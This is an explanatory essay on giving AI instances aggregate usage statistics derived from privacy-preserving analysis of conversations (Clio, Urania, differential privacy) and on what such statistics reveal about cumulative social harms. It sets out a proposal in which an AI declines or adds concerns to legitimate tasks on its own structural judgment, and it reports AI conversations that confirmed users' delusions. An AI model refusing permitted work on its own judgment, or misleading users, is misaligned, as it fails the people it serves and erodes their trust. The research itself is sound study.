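# Supplying individual AI instances with aggregate usage context from privacy-preserving analysis

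## What one conversation cannot show an AI system

Aggregate usage context means statistics about many conversations with an AI system that the developer makes available to an individual running copy of it. Developers already produce such statistics for their own staff and for publication. The proposal would also give them to the AI system while it works, so that it can take account of social effects that arise from thousands of similar requests and can't be seen in any single one. The idea draws on methods for analysing private data and on arguments about slow, cumulative harm from AI. It also raises issues under data protection law, because the statistics come from private conversations, and under competition law, because each developer sees only its own share of AI use and would have to compare figures with its rivals to see more.

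### What an instance can read

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers that stays fixed once training ends. A developer runs the same file for many people at once. Each running copy, called an instance, works on one conversation or task. All instances of a model share the same numbers, and therefore the same general knowledge and habits, but each has its own context, which is the text, images and files that the model takes as input when it produces the next piece of its reply.

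Several parties contribute to that context. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 22 January 2026 and uses in training, describes these parties and how the company intends its model Claude to behave. A business that builds a product on the model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user may never see. The user writes messages. Attached documents, search results and the output of other software also enter the context, and Anthropic wants the model to treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. Some products add notes from earlier conversations with the same person, though Claude can also run without lasting memory.

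An AI instance normally sees nothing from other users' conversations. If ten thousand people ask for the same kind of letter on the same morning, ten thousand instances receive one request each, and every context looks as it would if nobody else had asked. An instance that divides a long job among several others does get their results back, but only for that job. An instance with a web search tool could also find statistics that its developer has published. For example, Anthropic (2026) released aggregate data from three outside research projects on Claude conversations from April and May of that year. Such data describe a past period and are limited to the questions those researchers studied.

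Anthropic treats an instance's narrow view as a reason for restraint. Its constitution considers an instance that, partway through a task, finds evidence that the business it is working for is committing massive fraud. The instance may not know of an innocent explanation, or whether someone else is already investigating. It often cannot gather more information or consult a colleague, and the evidence may have been planted to deceive it. Because the same model runs in many conversations, a mistake can also be repeated across them. A single instance has to take this last reason on trust, because its context gives it no way to find out whether the same mistake is happening elsewhere.

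### Imagining a thousand users

A model can reason about other conversations without any data on them. Anthropic recommends that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them, because a reply works more like a policy than an individual choice. The model should probably answer a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, since most of the senders are probably curious or careful, the facts are easy to find, and a refusal would insult the majority while barely hindering anyone who meant harm. Other tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million meant harm.

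For misuse this works rather well, and it works without a head count. What matters is a proportion, the share of senders who would do harm, together with how much harm they could do. If an answer does more good than harm over a thousand senders, it does so over ten thousand with the same mix of motives. The total drops out. (A measured proportion would still be better than an imagined one.)

Some harms are different because the damage from one more request depends on how many came before it. One household drawing water from a river in a drought does negligible damage, and so does the tenth, but at some point the river runs dry. Judging harms like this requires knowing the total number of requests. The exercise of imagining a thousand users only assumes a total, so it looks the same whether twelve people are making the request or nearly everyone is.

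### Structural effects and structural judgment

A structural effect is a change in how a society works that results from many separate uses of AI together and not from any single one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the worry about such effects, starting with why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people in order to run, so a state that depends on its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot go too far against them. AI that does the same work more cheaply removes this need, and deliberate steering then loses much of its force. Each step can be acceptable to whoever takes it, since a firm that delegates its decisions to AI keeps up with its competitors and a ministry that does so saves money.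 Human influence could erode through the sum of such delegations, even if every AI system follows its local instructions exactly. An instance makes a structural judgment when it assesses whether its help on the task at hand adds to a harmful effect of this kind.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human control, and even in extinction. That is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in their account and in a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The case for aggregate usage context needs only the much weaker premise that some uses of AI do cumulative harm, at any scale, and that this harm is hard to spot from inside one task.

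In a hypothetical case, a town plans to build on a playing field and invites objections, and residents send long letters. The official in charge gives the letters to an AI assistant and asks for a short summary and a courteous reply to each resident. The replies go out, the summary goes into the file, and no official reads the letters.

This seems reasonable as a single request. The official is short of time, the residents get an answer sooner, and a careful summary may well be better than a tired skim at the end of the day. If the summary misses something, residents can still speak to a councillor or write to the local paper. But if most towns did the same, people would still write and get polite answers, while officials would no longer read an angry letter, go to look at the field and change the plan. Kulveit and colleagues consider this sort of discretion important because human officials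 who interpret and apply the rules tie a state to human values. They expect that public consultations might lose their effect as states come to depend less on people's cooperation. If one model wrote most of the summaries, a type of objection that it tends to underrate would also disappear from every town's file at once.

The instance in the town hall receives the same letters, system prompt and request in both situations, but the best help may differ. A good summary is enough if the practice is rare, but if it is nearly universal, the instance might do better to pick out a handful of letters and suggest that the official read them in full.

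A model could make that suggestion every time without any statistics, and for this one task that may be right. But almost any task, from drafting condolence notes to marking homework, could have a bad cumulative effect if enough people asked for it, and a model that attached a caution to all of them would be tiresome and less useful. Anthropic counts excessive warnings and moralising as faults, and does not regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A population figure would help an instance tell which of the many conceivable structural effects is happening.

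Anthropic's constitution already asks Claude to bear in mind harms to the structures that support public discourse, collective decisions and self-government. It also asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison fits the town hall case poorly, because a soldier can see from his own position that the order is wrong, whereas the official's request is legitimate and is troubling only because of what is happening in other town halls.

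### The proposal, and three things it resembles

Under the proposal, a developer analyses its users' conversations by a method meant to keep each one private, as Anthropic does with a tool called Anthropic Insights. The developer derives figures about types of task, such as how often people ask for them and how that has changed, and puts the relevant figures into the context of instances working on those tasks. Each instance weighs the figures in a structural judgment and, depending on the result, helps as asked, helps while raising a concern, offers to do the job another way, or declines. The town official's assistant would receive a line or two on how common it has become for local governments to answer objections without reading them, but nothing about any particular town or person.

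Like aggregate usage context, a memory feature brings in information from outside the present conversation, but it stores facts about one person and passes them to later instances that serve that person. An assistant with memory might have access to last year's consultation, but its context would still contain nothing about the next town.

Training on conversations carries information from many users to every later instance. Because training works by changing the model's weights, the information arrives only with a new version of the model, and it appears as a change in behaviour rather than as a figure that anyone could read or check. A model trained on many consultation summaries may get better at writing them without gaining a count of the towns.

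Monitoring for misuse is the closest practice to this proposal, because it also looks for patterns that single conversations hide. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), an early account of the tool that became Anthropic Insights, describes a network of automated accounts that the company found in late September 2024. The accounts used similarly built prompts to mass-produce spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did, and Anthropic removed them. The proposal differs in who gets the information and what they do with it. In the spam case, the patterns went to human analysts and enforcement staff, who were looking for violations and could close accounts. The town officials break no rules, individually or together, so closing their accounts would make no sense. Any change would have to be in how the assistant helps them.

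A weaker form of the proposal already exists. Anthropic tells Claude to give weight to the company's more specific guidelines partly because the company has "visibility into patterns across many interactions" that individual conversations may not reveal. Instances therefore receive knowledge about the population as advice, after people at Anthropic have decided what follows from it, and some of the guidelines serve mainly as training material. Under the proposal, an instance would get the aggregate figures and have to work out what follows from them itself. The constitution leaves some room for this, since Anthropic expects to allow Claude more independent judgment as tools for sharing context and verifying claims develop.

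No one seems to have publicly reported giving aggregate usage data to live instances. Anthropic says its aggregate data go to its own research teams, to outside researchers and, where the data point to violations, to its safeguards staff. It does not list live instances among the recipients. A search of research preprints as of 4 December 2026 found no account of any developer giving population-level statistics to instances at work. The search did not cover the news or the wider web, so such an account may exist. Without one, there is no trial of the whole arrangement to draw on, and the proposal has to be judged on evidence about its parts.

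The work of Kulveit and colleagues motivates supplying aggregate usage context, but it also suggests a limit to the approach. They want better measurement, including of AI's role in forming policy, and aggregate usage context would put one such measurement to immediate use. They also hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be sufficient, and that the more value people give up by keeping a safeguard, the stronger their incentive to get around it. For example, an official who finds one assistant's suggestions a nuisance can switch to another.

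## How private conversations are turned into aggregate statistics

A developer that wants to tell the town official's assistant how common its task has become must first count such tasks without passing on what the official or the residents wrote. The best-documented system for this is Anthropic Insights, which was called Clio when Anthropic published its design in December 2024. Google's Urania is a similar system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Anthropic's lacks, but the guarantee means losing some detail.

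### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the official works in Dunmere, an invented town, and uses Claude on a personal subscription. She pastes in 43 letters about the Mill Lane playing field. One is from Mrs Hale of 6 Mill Lane, who has a son with asthma and worries about building dust. The official asks for a one-page summary and a reply to each writer, then asks Claude to shorten the replies.

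Anthropic's system analyses only a random sample of conversations. Anthropic has sometimes sampled whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of being included. At other times it has sampled Claude's individual replies and kept one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. Staff can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, as they did before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics and voting.

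A model then reads the conversation and answers several questions about it, called facets. A short program can handle some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, the 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, with instructions to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For the Dunmere conversation, the answer about the user's request might be "to summarize letters objecting to a building plan and draft a polite reply to each writer". The language is English, and the conversation gets a 1 on a scale of concern from 1 to 5. If the model has followed its instructions, its answers don't mention Mrs Hale, her street or her son's asthma.

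The next step turns the answer about the request into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions. The official's sentence would be near "summarize replies to a parents' survey", and perhaps also near "write a letter objecting to a building plan", which comes from the other side of the same dispute. Which one is closer depends on the wording of the facet. The two planning conversations would tend to be closer together if the facet were a question about the topic rather than the task.

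The system sorts these positions into groups by a method called k-means clustering. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In this way it tries to make the total squared distance between conversations and their centres small:

$$\sum_i \lVert e_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2$$

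Here $e_i$ is the position of conversation $i$ and $c_{a(i)}$ is the centre of its group. Staff choose the number of groups, $k$, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own group. The company also found that conversations spread out continuously, so the border around the official's group is somewhat arbitrary, as is the number of conversations inside it. This example assumes there are 380.

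The system keeps a cluster only if it exceeds a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of different accounts. The account minimum stops one busy person from forming a cluster alone. If only a handful of officials in the sample had asked for this kind of help, their cluster could be dropped at this point or merged into a larger one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes merging some clusters that are too small to release separately.

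A stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version) then receives 50 of the short answers from inside the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. It writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a title of at most ten words, again without private details. The Dunmere conversation is now in a cluster titled "Summarize public feedback and draft official replies". The model also groups clusters under broader headings, perhaps "Draft professional correspondence" for this one, so that staff can browse thousands of them.

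Finally, a model checks the text of each cluster and removes any cluster that contains private information. Anthropic tested the whole sequence by scoring text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). It accepts a score of 3, which means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the short answers scored 1 or 2. No cluster description scored below 4. The afternoon's work in Dunmere is reflected only in a cluster's title, its description and a count of 380, to which that work adds one.

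Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* distinguishes this research tool from a version for safety work, whose results authorized staff can trace back to accounts. The safety version, which Anthropic used to find the spam network mentioned earlier, also omits the minimum cluster size and the final check. Aggregate usage context would have to come from the research version, because an instance might repeat anything in its context to a user.

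### Accuracy tests from 2024

Anthropic tested the system mainly on synthetic conversations, so that it knew the correct category for each one. Staff wrote 20 broad categories, and Claude generated 19,476 conversations within them in 15 languages. The system grouped the conversations into small clusters and then matched the clusters to the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and stayed above 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful topics, it put 84% in the right category. Anthropic thinks this set was of lower quality because Claude had been evasive when writing it.

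Staff also checked the individual steps by hand, using both ordinary conversations and ones that safety software had flagged. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These results are good evidence for a broad picture of what people use Claude for, but weaker evidence for a narrow count. A system could distinguish financial planning from theology almost perfectly and still do badly at the much harder task of distinguishing officials who answer objections from residents who write them. Anthropic also warns that the tests covered only facets about a conversation's topic, so they don't support figures on, for example, how Claude behaved or how users felt.

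### What differential privacy guarantees

Each layer of Anthropic's system makes exposure less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the minimum cluster size to k-anonymity, the rule that at least k people must share any released record. The other layers depend on how well a particular model follows its prompt, and a later model may follow it better or worse. Anthropic acknowledges that it found formal guarantees hard to apply to free-text descriptions and relied instead on several imperfect layers and on testing.

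Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a procedure publishes. Take a set of conversations $x$ and another set $x'$ that differs from it by one conversation, added or removed. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

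Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a normally tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Without the Dunmere conversation, the developer might have a 10% chance of publishing a cluster about replies to planning objections. If δ is zero, adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most 10.4% at an epsilon of 0.04, 27% at an epsilon of 1, and 99% at an epsilon of 5. At 0.04, someone who sees the cluster therefore learns almost nothing about whether the official's conversation was in the data, but at 5 they could in principle learn a great deal. These figures are worst cases, and the real change is usually smaller.

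Privacy losses from separate releases add up, so a developer divides a total allowance, called a privacy budget, among its analyses. Further processing of a released result adds no loss, provided that nobody goes back to the conversations. A developer could therefore put the same aggregate figure into a million contexts without any further loss of privacy under this definition.

### Google's Urania and the detail it gives up

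Urania begins much as Anthropic's tool does, by summarising each conversation in one sentence and embedding the summary. In ordinary k-means, each cluster's centre is the average of its members' positions, so it reveals a little about every member. Urania therefore uses a private form of k-means that adds random noise as it computes the centres. Urania then assigns the Dunmere conversation to the nearest noisy centre but does not release that assignment. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

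Urania's title-writing model never sees the conversations, because it could repeat something from them in a title. The program samples conversations from each cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words. The title-writing model then writes the title from these words alone. For the Dunmere cluster, these words might be "government", "correspondence" and "housing". If "objection" is not on the fixed list, the model could only include it in the title by guessing.

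The keyword list could also identify someone if it contained, for example, a rare surname. In one version of Urania, a model proposes three to five words for each conversation, and the program keeps a word only if its noisy count is high enough. This step, known as partition selection, leaves several thousand words, which a model cuts to about 200. Another version takes its list from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This uses none of the privacy budget, but the list may lack words for new topics.

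Liu and colleagues tested how much Urania's privacy protections reduce its usefulness by comparing it with a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal protection. They used a copy because Anthropic's code is not public. They ran both systems on another public collection of conversations and measured what share of the copy's topics Urania recovered. The total epsilon in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

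| Setting | Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Total epsilon | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which produces fewer usable centres as the privacy budget shrinks and puts many of them where there are few or no conversations. Noise in the counts matters much less, since at an epsilon of 1 a cluster's noisy size is typically off by only one or two conversations. Even the "high privacy" setting has a total epsilon of 5, the value at which the chance in the Dunmere example could rise from 10% to 99%.

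Urania's titles also lost detail. The copy of Clio filed a question about a Bash script under "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", while Urania filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Urania filed an exchange about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still chose Urania's summaries in 62 to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored the summaries separately. Liu and colleagues suspect human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

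### Two million image conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), published in November, analysed 2.1 million conversations with Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's Gemini assistant, from 90 days in early 2026. The researchers looked at no images or individual prompts. Urania sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, with titles such as "Custom Business Card Design and Content Edits". A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and the researchers received only the percentages for each cluster. As an extra precaution, they dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

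The study reports a total epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation, less than a hundredth of the strictest setting in the original tests. Sampling probably explains much of the difference. If each conversation enters the data with only a small probability $q$, an analysis with an epsilon of $\varepsilon$ on the sample has a smaller epsilon of $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$ for the whole population. For example, if one conversation in a thousand is sampled, an epsilon of 3.7 falls to just under 0.04. A larger dataset also helps, because the same amount of noise matters less in a bigger cluster.

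Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their figures as a guide to direction and rough order, not precise measurements. Their privacy method prevented them from checking the model's classifications against the conversations. They also worked from text alone, so they learned very little from a user who uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this". Among recreational images, they kept only the clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media or blog posts. That makes sense for a study of viral trends, but a search for unnoticed changes in society would need the clusters they left out.

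### Other developers

Less information is available about OpenAI's and Microsoft's methods. Anthropic cites two studies from 2024. Suri and colleagues sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories, and Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. Both companies may well use different methods now. Liu and colleagues describe Urania as the first differentially private system for summarizing conversations, so the earlier studies presumably relied on weaker privacy protections.

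Google uses more than one approach. Tucker-Ray and colleagues mention ATLAS, a 2026 Google study of how AI use spreads through work and daily life, based on 15 million de-identified interactions. Removing identifying details is the same general kind of precaution as Anthropic's layers and provides no formal privacy guarantee by itself. Two newer methods from 2026, CALLIOPE and SHIP, are differentially private like Urania, and CALLIOPE doesn't use embeddings. Formal guarantees are therefore available, and at least one large developer has applied them to real traffic, but Anthropic's tool, the closest to the proposal, still depends on layers of heuristics.

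### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic began partnerships with three outside research teams as part of a pilot. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude, and an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves its users. Each team wrote its own facets, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the analysis tool could handle.

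The outside teams could not read any Claude conversations, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic's researchers avoid this problem by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

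After legal and privacy staff approved the final questions, Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each team, from a period in April and May. Before release, staff read every open-ended cluster and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, which accounted for 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. They also withdrew one of the Oxford team's facets because they strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made its clusters misleading. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic published its account in August. By then the newest conversations were more than two months old, and the project had lasted about half a year.

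### Speed and coverage for a live feed

Computing adds little to the time or expense of this analysis. In 2024, Anthropic put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, almost all of it for the model that answers the facet questions. At that price, a weekly sample of a million conversations would cost about $500. The pilot took months because people had to agree on terms, word the questions, review them and check the output. Anthropic's own staff can move faster. They used the tool to watch for unexpected problems after a product launch in October 2024, and their paper that December included conversations from mid-November.

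A feed for live instances could avoid some of the pilot's delays, because the developer would need no contracts with outside teams and could approve a fixed set of questions once and repeat them every week. The manual check is harder to drop. A person caught the Oxford team's faulty facet in the pilot before the researchers used it, but an automatic feed could have sent the same fault to every instance working on the subject before anyone noticed. In 2024, Anthropic regarded the tool's output as a starting point that needed further validation before anyone based decisions on it, and asked for more rigorous analysis and human oversight before any automated action.

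Coverage may be a bigger problem than speed. The pilot included only Anthropic's plans for individuals (Free, Pro and Max), and for Claude Code only users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses Claude through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The official in Dunmere could enter the sample only because she had a personal subscription. Many real officials would use a workplace account or a program that their council had bought, so they would not be counted. This matters because when a ministry or a firm hands its decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it will mostly do so through business products. The gap comes from policies and agreements rather than technology, since Anthropic already runs the safety version of the tool on some API traffic.

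Rare tasks are hard to count even when the sample includes them. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an official answering objections, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them, give or take about five by chance. The cluster might also fall below the minimum size, which Anthropic plans to raise substantially in future studies to protect privacy. Larger samples would help with both problems. The developer would then have to multiply the share by its total traffic to estimate the total number of these conversations, which is the figure that matters for a structural judgment.

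Formal privacy would be harder to maintain in a feed than in a single study. Liu and colleagues leave continuous updating as an open problem because the clusters and keywords have to change as new conversations arrive. Their guarantee, like the one in the Nano Banana study, also protects a single conversation rather than everything one person has written. Someone who used an assistant once a week could appear in 52 weekly releases a year. With an epsilon of 0.04 for each release, that person's total epsilon could reach about 2, enough to raise the 10% chance in the earlier example to 74%.

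Fixed questions with a short list of possible answers would ease several of these difficulties. The program would only tally the answers, so staff would have no free-text descriptions to check. It would also need no private clustering, the step at which Urania loses most of its detail. With an epsilon of 0.1, the noise in a single count would typically be about 14 conversations, which is small in a count of several thousand. But fixed questions cover only what somebody thought to ask about. If nobody at the developer has wondered whether officials still read the letters they receive, the feed will contain no figure for it, whereas open-ended clustering might have brought the subject to someone's attention.

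## What usage statistics reveal about society-wide effects, and what they miss

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude was weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of its four authors, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study comes fairly close to the worry behind supplying aggregate usage context.

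### A search for disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In one of their examples, which could come from Dunmere, someone wants to save a forest from a development project but has no time to write a public comment, so they ask an AI to draft it. If the comment misstates their position, their action does not express their values, even though they understand the facts and know what they care about.

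A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what they did after the conversation. The researchers therefore rated each conversation for potential, meaning whether it could lead to such a result. They used three scales, each running from none to severe.

| Potential for | Example of mild | Example of severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
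| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The conversations came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for disempowerment potential and for four conditions that might make harm more likely. The most common of these was severe vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with each condition.

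To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Random guessing would come within one level between half and three-quarters of the time. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the test is decent evidence that Opus can recognize one, but much weaker evidence that it can measure very low rates accurately. The figure for severe reality distortion amounts to roughly 1,100 conversations, about 1% of those that passed the filter. If Opus wrongly gave the top rating to one in a hundred of the others, those errors could account for the whole figure, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out. The filter also misses some cases. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues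 warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

The differences between subjects are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were well off. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was about 3% for legal and government matters, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Because coding lowers the average across Claude's traffic, that average would mislead an instance whose user is asking about a divorce.

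### What the totals add

Many of the severe conversations would worry anyone who read them. In one cluster, the AI told users over dozens of messages that family members or intelligence services really were conspiring against them. An instance can see without statistics that it should stop doing this, but the totals show the scale of the problem. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential for reality distortion.

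User ratings are a better example of something the instance can't see. Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than of conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. A user who is being misled can seem satisfied within a conversation, and only a comparison across many conversations shows that satisfaction is a poor guide here.

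Sharma and colleagues also used the ratings data to track change over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June, though it stayed below 10%. More people were discussing personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not attribute the increase to any one cause. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have complained less about plain failures as models improved, which would leave troubled conversations as a larger share of what people rated. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over months.

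These statistics are useful, but they add up harms to individuals, and a structural effect need not involve any. A council could stop listening to its residents while everyone involved thinks clearly and does what they mean to do. The official in Dunmere isn't deluded, she hasn't asked Claude what is right, and she would probably score "none" on all three scales. The filter might also have removed her conversation. Sharma and colleagues accept that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

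### How much work people hand over

For a town hall, it matters more what kind of work people give to AI and how closely they supervise it. The Stanford team in Anthropic's 2026 pilot studied both. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 249,834 Claude.ai conversations by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. "Consequential" tasks affect outsiders, are hard to reverse or matter a lot within an organization. "High-stakes" tasks are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal impact. The Dunmere replies would probably count as consequential, since they go to 43 residents and nobody can unsend them.

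By this measure, 44% of tasks were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. Anthropic reported the combined 56% as "over half of Claude conversations", but that figure excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to rate. Conversations with consequential or high-stakes tasks made up about 37% of all conversations. Both figures are correct, but an instance that received either one without its denominator could easily misread it.

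Shao and colleagues also found that the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18%. The AI did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making slide decks, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. People used its output unchanged in 21% of trivial tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones. These last two figures are probably too high, because some people would have edited the text later.

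One of these results fits two opposite interpretations. The share of users who mainly reworked the output fell from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on high-stakes tasks, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one place as people checking answers more closely before relying on them, and in another as a possible weakening of human oversight where it matters most.

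Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and firms use Claude, divides use into automation and augmentation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which draws on the Index, describes automation as Claude carrying out a task with little or no human involvement, and augmentation as people using Claude to learn, check their work or improve something step by step. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic classed about 50% of use on Claude.ai as automation. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the figure was 77%.

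The AI worked largely alone in about half of Claude.ai conversations according to the Index, and in 18% according to the Stanford team. The samples are some months apart, and habits may have changed, but the different definitions probably explain much of the gap. A user who gives one clear instruction and accepts the result could count as automating under one scheme and as leading under the other. An instance could therefore learn that delegation is common or fairly unusual, depending on which study the developer chose.

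### Errors nobody can check

Anthropic's guidance for its outside partners describes a common fault in such analysis, asking a question that requires an answer for every conversation. If researchers ask for a criticism of Claude's behaviour each time, the model will produce one, however small, even where Claude behaved well. Anthropic gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running, for which the model might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, a developer might ask of every town-hall conversation, "How does this use of AI weaken public consultation?" The answers would include a weakness even for an official who had read every letter and only wanted her spelling corrected, so all consultations would appear to be in decline. Including an option such as "nothing notable" prevents this. The Stanford question about stakes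 had one, and a third of the conversations fell into that category.

Cluster descriptions also tend toward the worst interpretation, partly by design. The model that writes them is prompted to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That is sensible in a search for abuse, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. But it also means that, in Anthropic's examples, ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging can become "overconfidence". The official's cluster, "Summarize public feedback and draft official replies", might come out as "Deflect citizens' objections with automated replies". That title would partly decide an instance's structural judgment before the instance reached the number.

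Wording also matters in less obvious ways. Shao and colleagues tested each draft question on ten public conversations, and at first the model agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%. This was a real improvement, but they measured it on the same conversations they had used to revise the questions, so it is little evidence of how well the questions worked on the other quarter of a million. They couldn't repeat the check on Claude's own data because nobody may read those conversations. In the town-hall case, the transcript shows whether the user asked for a summary of the letters, but not whether the user relied on the summary in place of the letters. The model would probably answer the second question anyway, and the resulting percentage would look as reliable as the first.

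Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and a topic that fills one cluster in March may be spread over three in April. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation is assigned to only one cluster. The count of 380 for the official's cluster could fall to 250 even if officials' usage stayed the same. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-category questions and uses the clusters to see what each category contains.

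### From conversations to decisions

Even if all these errors were gone and the developer knew exactly how many of its conversations involved officials answering objections, it wouldn't know how many consultations AI had handled. One official might paste 43 letters into one conversation, while another opens a new conversation for each letter. If the count doubled in a year, the practice might have spread to twice as many towns, which is the only one of the possible changes here that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But officials might also have split up their work differently, a new planning law might have required more consultations, or some users might have switched from a rival's product. To turn conversations into a share of decisions, the developer would need the total number of consultations, including those in towns that never use AI, and that number would have to come from government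 records.

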